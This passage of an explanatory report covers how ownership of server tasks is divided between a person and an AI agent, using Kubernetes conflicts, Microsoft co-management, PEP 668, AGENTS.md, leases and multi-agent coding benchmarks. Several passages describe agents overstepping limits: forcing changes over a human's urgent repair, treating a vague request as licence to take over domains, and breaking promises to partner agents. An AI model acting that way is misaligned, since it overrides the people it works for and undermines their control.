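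- If the manager is a tool that people typically use for manual changes, such as kubectl, Kluctl treats the change as temporary and overwrites it.
- If it is any other manager, Kluctl leaves the value alone and warns the user.
- Users can tell Kluctl to force every setting, all the settings of one object, or a single setting.

Someone who wants to keep a manual change can make it under a different manager name, such as "admin-override". This works if everyone knows the convention, but Maria may not, and the next time Kluctl runs, it could undo an urgent repair she made with kubectl. An agent on her server should instead keep manual changes by default, because they often reflect a decision a person has just made.

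### Should an AI agent force a change?

The Kubernetes documentation strongly recommends that controllers always force conflicts on objects they own and manage, because the controllers may be unable to resolve those conflicts. Kubernetes' *Server Side Apply Is Great And You Should Be Using It* (2022) explains the reasoning. A controller usually changes only a few settings, so it is unlikely to conflict with another controller over them. The autoscaler also can't detect whether somebody turned it on by mistake and has no convenient way to report an error to people. Since it can't do anything useful with a refusal, it may as well force the change.

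The same article makes an exception for deployment systems, which automatically send new versions of an application to the cluster. These can change anything, so they could conflict with any controller. For example, a deployment system might apply three copies because that is the number in its files, when the autoscaler has calculated that the site needs ten. A deployment system might also overwrite an urgent repair that an engineer made by hand. It can't distinguish the repair from an accidental or unauthorized change, so the article recommends that it report the conflict to a person, who can reject the repair or update the files to match.

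Maria's agent is more like a deployment system than an autoscaler. It has administrator rights over every setting, and it can ask her why she chose four copies. Neither reason for forcing applies to it, so it should stop and ask when its change is refused. An agent that can adjust only one setting has a stronger case for forcing, but even that agent can tell someone what it has done.

Some evidence suggests that agents can use such a warning. Lyu and colleagues built a system that notifies an agent when another agent changes something it has read, and lets it decide whether its plan still holds. With a low-cost model, agents misjudged whether a change mattered in 5% of trials. On ten tasks designed to cause conflicts, the system came within 5% of the correctness achieved by running the agents one after another, and it finished 1.4 times as fast. Agents without any coordination succeeded in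 13% of trials. However, the system could also undo changes that arrived in the wrong order, so these results aren't due to the notices alone. The experiment also tested whether agents could repair their own plans, not whether they would leave a setting to someone else.

Notices alone can cause a loop. In an example from the same paper, one agent sets *x* to half of *y* while another sets *y* to half of *x*. Each change makes the other agent's last result outdated, so both keep correcting their numbers forever. Lyu and colleagues prevent this by ranking the agents before they start and sending notices only from higher-priority agents to lower-priority ones. If both numbers start at 8, the higher-priority agent sets *x* to 4, the other sets *y* to 2, and both stop. Ownership could also prevent a loop over a single setting, because Maria's value stays in place while the agent asks about it.

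*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) presents a different approach, STORM, which checks agents' changes to shared files. When STORM rejects a change, it gives the agent the file's current contents and shows what has changed since the agent last read it. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. Reserving the file makes sense when both agents have an equal claim to it, but would be the wrong rule for Maria's number of copies, because STORM would reserve her setting for the agent that had just tried to change it.

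STORM's detailed rejections would still be useful to Maria's agent. One goal in the Kubernetes design document was for error messages to explain, as far as possible, why a conflict occurred. In LearnKube's example, the message includes the setting and its manager, "kubectl", but no reason for the value and nobody to contact. The first solution listed is to run the command again with force, and an agent trying to finish its task might do that. Maria could use a more informative manager name, such as "maria-weekend-sale", and tell the agent to force a change only if whoever manages the setting agrees.

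Asking takes time, though, and Maria may be asleep when the site goes down. She could give the agent permission in advance to do certain things without her, such as restoring one running copy if there are none, as long as it tells her. But this permission covers only one setting, and a deployment has dozens. The Kubernetes design document estimates that the record of field managers can take up as much as 60% of an object's size. A program can handle that much detail, but two parties deciding who looks after security updates would find it tedious to agree on each setting separately.

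## Assigning a whole function, and writing it down for an AI agent

Microsoft had a similar problem with Windows computers and chose larger units of ownership. Its older management program, Configuration Manager, runs on a company's own servers, while its newer one, Intune, is a cloud service. A company moving from one to the other can use both to manage the same computer, which Microsoft calls *co-management*. The company then assigns each *workload*, a whole function such as Windows Update policies, to one of the two.

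### One switch for each workload

Turning on co-management doesn't change who owns anything. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about co-management*, Configuration Manager keeps every workload until an administrator switches it. Microsoft's *How to switch Configuration Manager workloads to Intune* describes a slider for each workload, with three positions:

- **Configuration Manager** keeps the workload. This is the default.
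- **Pilot Intune** gives Intune the workload only on a chosen group of computers, so that staff can test the change. Each workload can have a different group.
- **Intune** gives Intune the workload on every co-managed Windows computer.

An administrator who has second thoughts can move the slider back.

Each computer stores the result as a single number, called the flags. MSEndpointMgr's *Moving to the Cloud. Co-management workloads and capabilities (revisited)* (2023) lists its component values. In the original numbering, 1 meant that co-management was on, and each of the seven workloads had its own power of two, such as 2 for compliance policies, 4 for resource access policies (which include Wi-Fi and VPN settings) and 16 for Windows Update policies. The flags are the sum of 1 and the values of all the workloads Intune owns. Because the values are powers of two, each total can come from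 only one combination.

The logs in Microsoft's *Troubleshoot co-management workloads* come from a computer whose flags are 7, which is 1 + 2 + 4. Intune therefore owns compliance and resource access. Before the Configuration Manager client (the part of the program on each computer) works on a workload, it compares the flags with that workload's value. It uses an operation called bitwise AND, which keeps a binary digit only if it is 1 in both numbers:

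| Workload | Flags | Workload's value | Result | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource access | 7 (00111) | 4 (00100) | 4 (00100) | Intune |
| Windows Update | 7 (00111) | 16 (10000) | 0 (00000) | Configuration Manager |

In the first case, the client logs that "a different management authority" has the workload and ends its job. In the second case, it keeps the workload. If an administrator also switched Windows Update policies to Intune, the flags would become 23 (10111 in binary) and the second check would give 16.

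The exact numbers are out of date. Since version 2111 of Configuration Manager, the starting value has been 8193 instead of 1, so a computer on which Intune owns only Windows Update policies has flags of 8209. Microsoft is also retiring the resource access workload. According to a reply in Microsoft Q&A's *Unable to upgrade to Configuration Manager 2403* (2024), companies must move it to Intune before they can install version 2403.

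Each workload has one bit, or a fixed group of bits, so the flags can't list two owners or none. This is possible because there are only two parties and one of them already managed everything. But the flags don't ensure that the owner does the work. Microsoft tells administrators to set up a workload in Intune before switching it, and to make sure one of the tools is always managing it. If they switched first, Configuration Manager would stop managing the workload because it no longer owned it, and Intune would have nothing to apply.

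A workload also covers less than its name might suggest. *Co-Management of Windows Updates Workloads* (arnabmitra, 2019) explains that after a company switches the Windows Update policies workload, Configuration Manager still handles updates for programs from other companies. Office updates belong to a separate workload. Configuration Manager's reports then list Windows updates as "Not Required" on the switched computers. A person or AI agent that reads only those reports could conclude that a computer needs no updates, when another system is handling them.

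### Settings left behind after a switch

Changing the flags doesn't remove the old owner's settings. When a company switches Endpoint Protection, which covers tools such as antivirus software, Configuration Manager's policies stay on each computer until the computer next checks in with Intune, whose policies then overwrite them. Microsoft designed it this way to keep computers protected during the switch. The autoscaler handover followed the same principle.

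When Endpoint Protection or device configuration is on the pilot setting, Intune applies policies to the pilot computers but doesn't remove a policy when an administrator unassigns it. It does that only once the workload has moved fully to Intune. A company could therefore finish a test, withdraw the test policy and still have the policy's settings on the pilot computers.

Other leftover settings can cause a gap. Patch My PC, which sells software for managing updates, describes three that can break Windows Update after the switch. One turns off automatic updates, which some administrators did years ago to stop duplicate notifications on Windows 7. Another stops the computer from contacting Microsoft's update servers. Intune can override an old setting only if it has an equivalent one, so the flags may correctly show Intune as the owner of a computer that isn't getting updates.

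Deleting the old setting may not be enough either. Microsoft's *Conflicting configurations (public preview)* warns that other services may write it back. Group Policy, an older way of sending settings to Windows computers, is a common cause. Co-management coordinates only Configuration Manager and Intune, so Group Policy can keep changing a setting however the flags are set.

Ownership can also be unclear before the record reaches a computer. *Co-management settings* (Guillory, 2022), written by a member of Microsoft's Intune team, describes how workloads on new computers could move between Intune and Configuration Manager during setup, which staff called "flip-flop". On Windows 11, enrolling a computer now creates a value that is 1 if Intune has authority and 2 if Configuration Manager does. An administrator can choose the value in advance, so both systems start with the same one. For the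 same reason, Maria should write her declaration before she gives the agent its first task.

### Python's marker for a second installer

The Python programming language has a simpler declaration, a single file. Many Linux systems come with Python because some of their own tools depend on it. Both the system's package manager and Python's own installer, pip, can add Python packages to such a system. *PEP 668* (Thomas, Klose and colleagues, 2021) describes how the two conflicted. When pip upgraded a package, it could delete the version that the package manager had installed. On Fedora, a single pip command could break dnf, the program people would normally use to repair the damage.

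The remedy is a file called EXTERNALLY-MANAGED, which the system's supplier places in Python's standard library folder. PyPA's *Externally Managed Environments*, the current specification from the group that maintains Python's packaging tools, requires an installer to check two things:

1. Is it running outside a *virtual environment*, which is a separate folder with its own packages?
2. Does the marker file exist?

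If both answers are yes, the installer stops and shows an error message, which the supplier can write in the file. In the specification's example for Debian, the message tells people to use Debian's own installer for system-wide packages and to create a virtual environment for anything else. Debian announced in February 2023 that its Python would soon carry the marker, according to the notice in git.coop's *Debian Bookworm PEP 668*.

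This refusal is more useful than the Kubernetes one, where the first suggested solution was to force the change, because it gives people two safe ways to get the package. They can still override it with the option "--break-system-packages", which is off by default and has a deliberately alarming name. Even then, under a second rule, pip should change files only in the folder where it installs its own packages, which limits the harm. It may install a newer version that takes precedence over the system's copy, which could still break something, but it leaves the system's files in place.

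Maria could combine the same three measures for her backups. She could state in the declaration that the agent must leave the backup job alone, add a note in the job itself on what to do if a copy is missing, and set the storage to reject deletions from the agent's account.

### Instruction files for agents

AI coding agents often read their standing instructions from a text file. One common format is AGENTS.md, a file in a project's main folder that lists whatever an agent needs to know, such as how to run the tests. More than 60,000 open-source projects use it. The format has no required fields, so Maria can add a heading for owners, but an agent has no fixed place to look for it, and a program can't easily check whether an entry is complete.

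If a project has several of these files, the one closest to the file being edited takes precedence. That rule works well for a large project whose parts follow different conventions, but less well for a server, where a domain such as security updates isn't confined to one folder. Maria would do better to keep a single declaration and have every instruction file point to it. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, recommends a similar approach to avoid having two sources that can contradict each other unnoticed. The code editor VS Code, for example, has a short AGENTS.md that sends agents to the project's existing instructions. Kearns adds that agents may differ in how they find and combine files, so Maria should check that hers follows the pointer.

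An explicit request from the user overrides everything in an AGENTS.md file. Maria needs this so that she can overrule her own declaration with a specific request like "restart the server now". But an agent might also treat a vague request like "look after the server" as permission to take over every domain, when Maria may only have wanted it to monitor the server. The declaration can prevent this by stating that a general request doesn't change who owns any domain.

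Kearns also advises projects to be exact about what is off limits. "Do not edit generated files" helps only if the agent can tell which files are generated. A better instruction names the folder and the source file to change instead. "Don't touch the backups" has the same problem, since the agent might not realize that a script called "sync-photos" is part of them. Kearns doesn't think such instructions should replace access controls, and whether agents reliably obey the instructions is a separate question.

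Sometimes an agent doesn't receive the file at all. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, the scheduling guide for its Hermes agent, explains that scheduled jobs load AGENTS.md and similar files only if the user gives the job a working directory. Maria could discuss the backups with Hermes in a chat, get a correct summary of who owns what, and still have a job at 3:00 that runs without the declaration. She should set the working directory for each job or put the relevant entry in the job's instructions.

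### What agent schedulers record

Programs that schedule work for agents already record some information about ownership, but they use "owner" to mean different things. OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, stores its scheduled jobs outside the language model, so they survive a restart. When an agent lists the jobs, each has a field that OpenClaw's *Manage automations* describes as the "resolved execution owner", which is the agent that will run the job. If OpenClaw can't determine the agent, the field is *null* (empty).

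The null is useful because it shows that a question is unanswered, which Microsoft's flags can't do. But even a valid entry covers only who will run the job, and that agent may have no duty to notice when the job has become pointless. OpenClaw also records who created a job, and that record doesn't change when an administrator edits the job. Newer releases record a human owner as well. OpenClaw advises administrators to check for jobs whose human owner has left, and to note them before upgrading. Its repair tool then saves the recorded creator as the owner of older jobs that don't have one.

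That is a reasonable way to fill an empty field, though the creator may have since handed the job to someone else. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for looking after cloud systems, has the same problem. Its task list has a "Created by" column, but Microsoft doesn't list a separate column for the current owner. If Maria is listed as the creator, a colleague knows whom to ask first but can't tell whether she still looks after the task.

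By default, a run started by Hermes's scheduler can't create, edit or remove other jobs, which prevents a job from endlessly scheduling more jobs. If a user lifts this restriction, the new jobs go into the same list as all the others, with "no special ownership", and the user can edit or delete any of them. However, the list may not show why a job exists. Nous Research recommends instructing the agent to list the existing jobs and update one of them, instead of creating a new job on every run.

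| Software | What it records or restricts | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The agent that will run a job, its creator and, in newer releases, a human owner | Whether anyone still needs the job |
| Azure SRE Agent | The user who created a task | Who looks after the task now |
| Hermes | Scheduled runs can't manage jobs unless a user allows it | Which domain a job belongs to |

None of this is a declaration of who owns a domain. Several jobs may serve one domain, such as one that copies a database and another that copies photographs, and some domains have no scheduled job.

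### Jobs that outlive their purpose

A recurring job is orphaned when the person who wanted it has gone or the reason for it no longer applies. In an invented example from tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit*, a user asks an agent for a reminder every Tuesday to check a connection between two systems. Six months later, the user has changed teams and the company has abandoned the connection, but the job still runs, using an expired password and posting to a closed channel.

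One of the two morning emails in February 2026 came from a real job of this kind. The essay suggests that agents may make such jobs more common, partly because people who ask for a weekly task rarely know when it should end. Someone who sets up a job by hand also learns where it is, while someone who asks an agent gets only a confirmation. This is a practitioner's argument, not a measurement of how many such jobs exist. It is plausible, though, and applies to Maria as much as to a large company.

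Turning off jobs that fail doesn't catch every job that has stopped being useful. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the software turns off a recurring job after ten failed runs in a row, but a run that works and can't deliver its result doesn't count toward the ten. OpenClaw marks the request as failed in the job's history, but a weekly report could keep running even though nobody receives it. A job that successfully does something useless, such as backing up an empty folder, has no failures to count.

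Linking a job to its owner's account is stricter, because in OpenClaw deleting the owner's account stops the next scheduled run. This rule suits personal reminders, but it would stop backups if Maria left the company and her colleagues deleted her account before anyone took over the job. Qlik, a data analysis software company, lets administrators reassign automations when the original owner is no longer available, but someone still has to remember to do it.

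An end date has the same drawback. Azure SRE Agent lets users set an end date or a maximum number of runs, and either would suit a job that adds copies of the application during a two-week sale. The backup should have a review date instead. The backup would keep running after that date, but anyone reading the declaration would know to check whether the entry is still right. A lease, by contrast, would end the claim if the holder stopped renewing it. When the agent creates a job for Maria, it should record who asked for it, why, which domain it serves and when to review it.

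### A declaration for Maria's server

On Maria's original web server, the agent used to install the security updates she chose. Suppose she has since turned on the operating system's automatic updates, so the agent no longer needs to install them. Her declaration could look like this:

```
OWNERS ON THE WEB SERVER
Maria keeps this file. Read it before changing anything.

Security updates
  Purpose     Fix known weaknesses within two days
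  Boundary    Software that came with the operating system.
              Not the website's add-ons. Not restarts.
  Owner       The automatic updater, daily at 04:00
  Contact     Maria: message, or phone if the site is down
  Done when   The log shows a successful run in the past 26 hours
  Others may  Read the log and report problems
  Review      March 1, 2027

Restarts
  Purpose     Let updates take effect at a quiet time
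  Boundary    The whole server and the web application
  Owner       Maria
  Contact     Maria, as above
  Done when   No installed update is waiting for a restart
  Others may  Tell Maria that a restart is due
  Depends on  The nightly backup: wait until it finishes
  Review      March 1, 2027

Nightly backup
  Purpose     Be able to restore the whole site as it was last night
  Boundary    The database and the users' photographs
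  Owner       Maria, through a scheduled job at 02:50
  Contact     Maria, as above
  Done when   There is a complete copy less than 26 hours old
  Others may  Check the copy's age and alert Maria.
              Do not create another backup job.
  Review      March 1, 2027

Certificate renewal
  Purpose     Keep browsers able to confirm the site's identity
  Boundary    The certificate for the website only
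  Owner       server-agent, started daily by a scheduled job
              (accepted December 4, 2026)
  Contact     The agent's task list; Maria if no reply in a day
  Done when   The certificate has at least ten days left
  Others may  Set an alarm. Maria may renew it, then tell the agent.
  Review      March 1, 2027

Number of running copies
  Purpose     Serve all visitors without running out of memory
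  Boundary    The web application only
  Owner       Maria
  Contact     Maria, as above
  Done when   The number matches Maria's current setting
  Others may  server-agent may start one copy if none is running,
              then tell Maria
  Review      March 1, 2027

Anything not listed
  The owner is unknown. Inspect it, leave it as it is and ask Maria.

General requests
  "Look after the server" does not change an owner.
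```

This declaration and the lookup procedure below combine parts from documented systems and older research. Nobody appears to have tested the combination, and no standard format for such a declaration appears to exist. AGENTS.md provides a place to put one, but each project decides what the file contains.

Some fields would be unnecessary if every owner were a person. The automatic updater can own a domain, but it can't answer messages, so the entry needs a separate contact. Maria is also accountable for the updater's results, as she would be under a RACI chart. The certificate entry records when the agent accepted the work, because a replacement agent would have to accept it too.

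Marking the owner of unlisted items as "unknown" is debatable, but it is more accurate than making Maria the default owner, and it leads the agent to ask. If Maria owned everything unlisted, much as Configuration Manager keeps every workload that nobody has switched, the record would have no blanks but could hide gaps. For example, it would show Maria as responsible for cleaning up the old log files even if nobody was doing it. With "unknown", the agent may ask a lot of questions in the first few weeks, so Maria should add an entry after each answer.

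If Maria needs more precision than a text file gives, she could easily make a structured file from these fields, and a program could then find entries with no owner or an old review date. Plain text is easier for her to read and correct, which probably matters more with five domains than with five hundred.

### Looking up an owner before acting

The agent can use the declaration in four steps:

1. **Identify the domain.** Work out which domains the request touches. There may be more than one, and part of the request may fall outside all of them.
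2. **Read the record.** For each domain, check the boundary, the owner, what others may do and the review date.
3. **Check for existing work.** Look at the scheduled jobs, the running services and the evidence listed under "Done when". Do this even for a domain the agent owns, because someone may have set up the same job without updating the file.
4. **Act, report or ask.** Choose according to what the first three steps found:

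| What the agent finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| It owns the domain, and the work isn't done | Does the work |
| It owns the domain, but someone else's job is already doing the work | Asks which job should stay |
| Another party owns the domain, and the work is done | Leaves it alone and tells the person who asked |
| Another party owns the domain, and the work isn't done | Alerts the contact and does only what the entry allows |
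| The domain isn't listed, the review date has passed, or the record doesn't match the server | Asks before changing anything |

The third step needs care because the first tool the agent checks may not show everything that affects a domain. Microsoft gives an example from Azure Update Manager, its service for updating servers. Even if an administrator sets it to "Never Reboot", Group Policy can still restart a server. An agent that read only the Update Manager setting would not expect the restart.

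The table deliberately has no row that lets the agent take over because the owner's work looks poor. If the agent thinks Maria's backup script is slow, it can tell her, but replacing the script would be a handover, which needs her agreement.

### "Keep this server patched"

Suppose Maria forgets that automatic updates are on and asks the agent to keep the server patched. The agent has the rights to do this. Without a lookup, it might reasonably create a job that installs all available updates at 3:00 every night and restarts the server when necessary. The server would then have two update jobs, and the first restart would interrupt the backup.

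With the lookup, the agent first works out what the request covers. "Patched" clearly includes security updates. It may also include the website's add-ons, which can have their own weaknesses, and some updates take effect only after a restart. So the request touches two listed domains, security updates and restarts, and one thing that isn't listed, the add-ons.

Next, it reads the entries, which list the automatic updater as the owner of the operating system's updates and Maria as the owner of restarts. Nobody is listed for the add-ons, and the security updates entry specifically excludes them. Maria's request is general, so it doesn't change either owner.

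The agent then checks the server. Automatic updates are on, and the log shows a successful run at 04:00 that morning. One of the new updates is waiting for a restart. The agent finds no job that updates the add-ons, and two of them are out of date.

The agent changes nothing yet. It tells Maria that the automatic updater already installs the operating system's security updates and last ran successfully at 04:00, and that one update needs a restart, which is hers to schedule. It also tells her that two add-ons are out of date and have no listed owner, and asks whether she wants it to take responsibility for them.

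This answer is more useful to Maria than a second update job or a simple "it's already done", which would have been true of the operating system but would have left the add-ons unpatched. If the agent had asked only "Are you sure?", she would have had to investigate the server herself.

If the last successful run had instead been nine days ago, the updater would still own the domain, but the evidence in its entry would be missing. The agent would alert Maria and include any error from the log. It wouldn't start its own update job, because the updater might recover the next night and then both would be running. If Maria can't be reached and attackers are already using one of the weaknesses, waiting could be worse than briefly duplicating the updater's work. Her current declaration doesn't cover that case. She could add a line that lets the agent install a single urgent update after trying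 to phone her, as long as it doesn't restart the server or create a recurring job.

She might also reply that she does want the agent to install all the updates from now on. That is a specific decision to change the owner, and she is entitled to make it. The agent should then arrange a handover, turn off the automatic updater once its own update job has worked, and ask her to correct the file.

In the original case, Maria agrees that the agent should look after the add-ons. The agent checks once more that no job for them exists, updates the two old add-ons and creates a weekly job. Maria adds an entry naming the agent as owner, so the next time anyone makes the same request, the agent can answer without asking her.

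## Claims that expire and shared records of finished work

The agent now owns the website's add-ons and keeps that job until Maria changes the entry. Other work on the server happens only once. Suppose the disk is filling up, and somebody needs to compress the users' oldest photographs to free space. Listing a permanent owner for this task would be odd, because it will be finished by next week. But two parties could still interfere with each other by doing it at the same time. Maria might start without telling the agent, or open a second session with the agent while the first is still working. A single task needs a claim that begins when somebody takes it on and ends when they finish or give up.

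### How a lease works

A *lease* is a claim on a piece of work that lapses unless its holder renews it. Suppose the agent takes on the photographs at 14:00, and claims on this server last 30 minutes:

1. **Acquire.** The agent checks that nobody holds the task and records its own name with an expiry time of 14:30. The check and the entry have to be a single operation, or Maria could claim the task in between.
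2. **Renew.** At 14:20 it is still working, so it moves the expiry time to 14:50.
3. **Release.** At 14:40 it finishes and removes its claim.
4. **Expire.** If it crashes at 14:25 instead, nobody renews the claim, which lapses at 14:50. Maria or another session can then take over.

Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, recommends a time limit on claims because a crashed program could otherwise hold one forever. A shorter limit lets others take over sooner after a crash, but it also makes a slow holder more likely to lose a task it is still doing.

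Leases fit domains less well. If the agent's claim on certificate renewal lapsed, the record would correctly drop an owner that had disappeared, but nobody would be renewing the certificate. For a lasting function like this, a missed lease renewal should alert Maria, and the entry should stay until she has arranged a replacement.

Kleppmann also separates locks that save effort from locks that protect data. If an effort-saving lock fails, somebody does the same work twice. In his example, a user gets the same email twice. An approximate lock would have been good enough for the two morning emails of February 2026. The photographs need a more reliable lock, because compressing a picture twice can permanently lower its quality, and two programs writing to the same file could ruin it.

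### When a stalled worker comes back

A lease can fail even if the system that issues it works perfectly. A program may stall in the middle of its work, for example while it clears unused memory, which has sometimes taken several minutes. It doesn't notice the delay. Kleppmann describes what can follow:

1. Client 1 acquires the lease and stalls.
2. The lease expires.
3. Client 2 acquires the lease and saves a new version of a file.
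4. Client 1 resumes, still treats the lease as its own, and overwrites the newer version.

The HBase database used to have this fault. Checking the expiry time just before saving doesn't fix it, because the program can stall between the check and the save. The network can also cause it by delivering a request late, and in one incident at GitHub the delay was about 90 seconds.

People stall too. Maria might open the site's settings file, take a phone call, and an hour later save her version over changes the agent made in the meantime.

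The remedy is to number the claims. The number goes up each time somebody acquires the lease, and the holder attaches its number to every change. The storage keeps the highest number it has received and rejects anything lower:

| Event | Highest number at the storage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 acquires the lease with number 33 and stalls | None yet | |
| The lease expires, and client 2 acquires it with number 34 | None yet | |
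| Client 2 saves its change with number 34 | 34 | Accepted |
| Client 1 resumes and tries to save with number 33 | 34 | Rejected |

Engineers call these numbers *fencing tokens*. The developers of etcd, a database for coordinating programs, have published a demonstration of the problem and the fix. Hazelcast documents a ready-made lock that issues the tokens.

The numbers are useless unless the storage checks them. An ordinary file on Maria's server accepts a change from any account with permission. She could have both parties save settings through a small script that records the highest number it has received and rejects any change with a lower one. Each party should also send its number when it first reads the settings. Otherwise, the script wouldn't receive number 34 until client 2 saved something, and it would accept a late change from client 1 that arrived before then.

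### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

At Amazon, a program that checked for newer work only once contributed to a major outage. DynamoDB is a database service on which many other Amazon services depend. Other programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan of which addresses to use. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans to a list of endpoints, which are the names that customers connect to. An Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied, but only before it starts on the list. On the night of October 19:

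1. One Enactor made its check and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans.
3. A second Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans to every endpoint and started a cleanup of old plans.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. The result of its check was by then out of date.
5. The cleanup deleted the old plan because it was many generations behind. This removed every address for the endpoint.

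New connections to DynamoDB in the region began to fail at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Deleting the active plan had also stopped every Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand. They finished by 2:25 AM, but other services had problems until the following afternoon.

The delayed Enactor behaved like Kleppmann's stalled client, although AWS does not describe the Enactors as holding leases. If the system receiving the changes had checked each one as it was made, it would probably have rejected the old plan. The cleanup made things much worse because it chose which plans to delete by their age and deleted one that was in use. AWS switched off both programs worldwide and promised to fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning the programs back on.

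The outage also exposed a weakness in leases themselves. Amazon's system for renting out virtual machines holds a lease on each physical server and renews it with a check every few minutes. Those checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases on healthy servers gradually ran out. Existing virtual machines kept running, but the system couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease.

When DynamoDB recovered, the system had so many leases to re-establish that its attempts timed out, and the retries lengthened the queue. Engineers had no set procedure for this. They limited incoming work, restarted some of the managing machines, and had all the leases back by 5:28 AM, about three hours after DynamoDB recovered. A missed renewal may therefore mean only that the holder couldn't reach the record. If Maria's list of claims is unavailable for an hour, the agent shouldn't assume afterwards that every task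 on it is free.

### Recording that the work is done

Even a lease that works perfectly doesn't show whether a task is finished. Suppose the agent compresses the photographs and releases its claim at 14:40. At 15:00, Maria finds the task unclaimed, claims it properly and compresses all the photographs again.

Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, measured this effect in June 2026 with grite, his own open-source tool for coordinating agents. Simulated agents repeatedly picked tasks from a shared pool under three arrangements. With no coordination, they could pick anything. With leases only, an agent had to claim a task before working on it. With leases and a shared record, agents also looked up which tasks were finished and skipped them. These are the results with 32 agents:

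| Arrangement | Completions that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Leases only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and a shared record | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Leases cut conflicting edits by about two-thirds because two agents could no longer work on the same task at the same time. But they did nothing to stop an agent from picking up a task that somebody else had finished earlier. In a separate run with deliberately heavy competition, Sarkar counted 36 repeated completions without coordination, 180 with leases only and none with the shared record. (These are counts rather than shares, so they don't show how much work each group completed.)

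The agents were scripts following fixed rules, not language models, and their tasks were abstract units rather than real code. A script required to skip finished tasks will always do so, so the 0% follows almost directly from the rule. The experiment shows what a shared record can do if every agent uses it, but not how often a language model would check it. An agent can also ignore grite's leases, and Sarkar has not yet measured how often that happens. The exact percentages depend on the size of the task pool, which stayed fixed as he added agents.

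Maria's declaration already has a record of finished work for each domain, in the "Done when" line. She could use a similar entry for a single task:

```
TASK      Compress photographs uploaded before 2024
Purpose   Free at least 40 GB on the main disk
Claim     No. 12, server-agent, until 14:50
Status    In progress
Progress  2019 to 2021 compressed; 2022 not started
```

When the agent finishes, it changes the status to "done" and leaves the entry in place. If it crashes, the claim expires but the progress line remains. The next holder takes over the work in whatever state it is in, as a controller does when it adopts an orphaned pod, so it needs to know which photographs to leave alone.

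### Language models and locks

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that real agents were bad at managing claims. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an early setup in which agents of equal rank chose tasks through a shared file with a lock. The agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, tried to acquire it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that the agents didn't understand what holding the lock meant, and that more prompting didn't help.

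Cursor then removed the lock and had the system reject an agent's edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but agents still chose small, safe tasks, and none took responsibility for the hard ones. Cursor eventually used planners that each owned part of the project, gave tasks to workers, and received a report when a worker finished.

This is a company's account of its own experiments, with models from around the end of 2025 and no controlled comparison. The lock also covered the whole coordination file, so a separate lease for each task might have caused less waiting. Still, Maria would be wise not to rely on the agent to remember its claims. A small program around the agent could acquire the lease when a task starts, renew it while the agent is running, and release it at the end.

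### Pairs of agents on the same code

Benchmarks show how agents divide work under more controlled conditions. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same code. The features were compatible, but the code for them usually overlapped. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. The pair succeeded only if their combined code passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent also tried to add both.

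Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent working alone. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced clashing edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate, because agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code that didn't work together. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had been told about its partner's work but acted as if that work wouldn't exist. Another 32% involved broken promises or promises that the partner couldn't check, and 26% involved poor communication. The 42% is discouraging for ownership declarations, because those agents had the information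 and didn't use it.

Some pairs divided the work well by naming exact files or lines and having both agents confirm the split, much as joint activity theory recommends. Pairs that shared a plan in their first message had clashing edits in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs.

Later results suggest that the penalty depends on how the agents are organized. *Relic* (2026) presents a system in which two agents each own a feature and neither is permanently in charge. On 47 CooperBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent completed 26, an ordinary pair 13 and a Relic pair 28. The gain over the ordinary pair is large, but the two-task lead over the single agent is too small to justify adding a second agent.

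### Declaring what a task will change

Claims on code also need boundaries. In *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026), each agent declares before starting work which files or parts of files it will change. It lists the changes it is sure to make separately from those it might need. An ordinary program compares the declarations and lets agents work at the same time if their plans are compatible, or makes them take turns if not. The system also uses leases with rising numbers, so an agent that has lost its claim can't keep making changes.

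The first trial covered only six pairs of features. Nikolaev's follow-up (2026), also titled *Claim Plane*, used 30 pairs from CooperBench, 15 that the benchmark labels as conflicting and 15 that it doesn't. One model wrote all the declarations in advance. Another then did the coding three times for each pair under four arrangements, making 360 runs:

| Arrangement | Runs in which both features worked | Runs in which agents took turns |
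|---|---|---|
| Work at the same time, without claims | 21 of 90 (23%) | 0% |
| Reserve everything declared at the start | 45 of 90 (50%) | 97% |
| Reserve certain changes at the start and possible ones when needed | 20 of 90 (22%) | 40% |
| Always take turns | 45 of 90 (50%) | 100% |

Reserving everything more than doubled the success rate, but mainly because almost every pair ended up taking turns, including in 42 of the 45 runs without a labeled conflict. Always taking turns worked equally well and needed no declarations. The whole gain came from the conflicting pairs, where successes rose from 3 to 27 out of 45. Successes among the other pairs stayed at 18, so the claims prevented interference but didn't improve the code itself.

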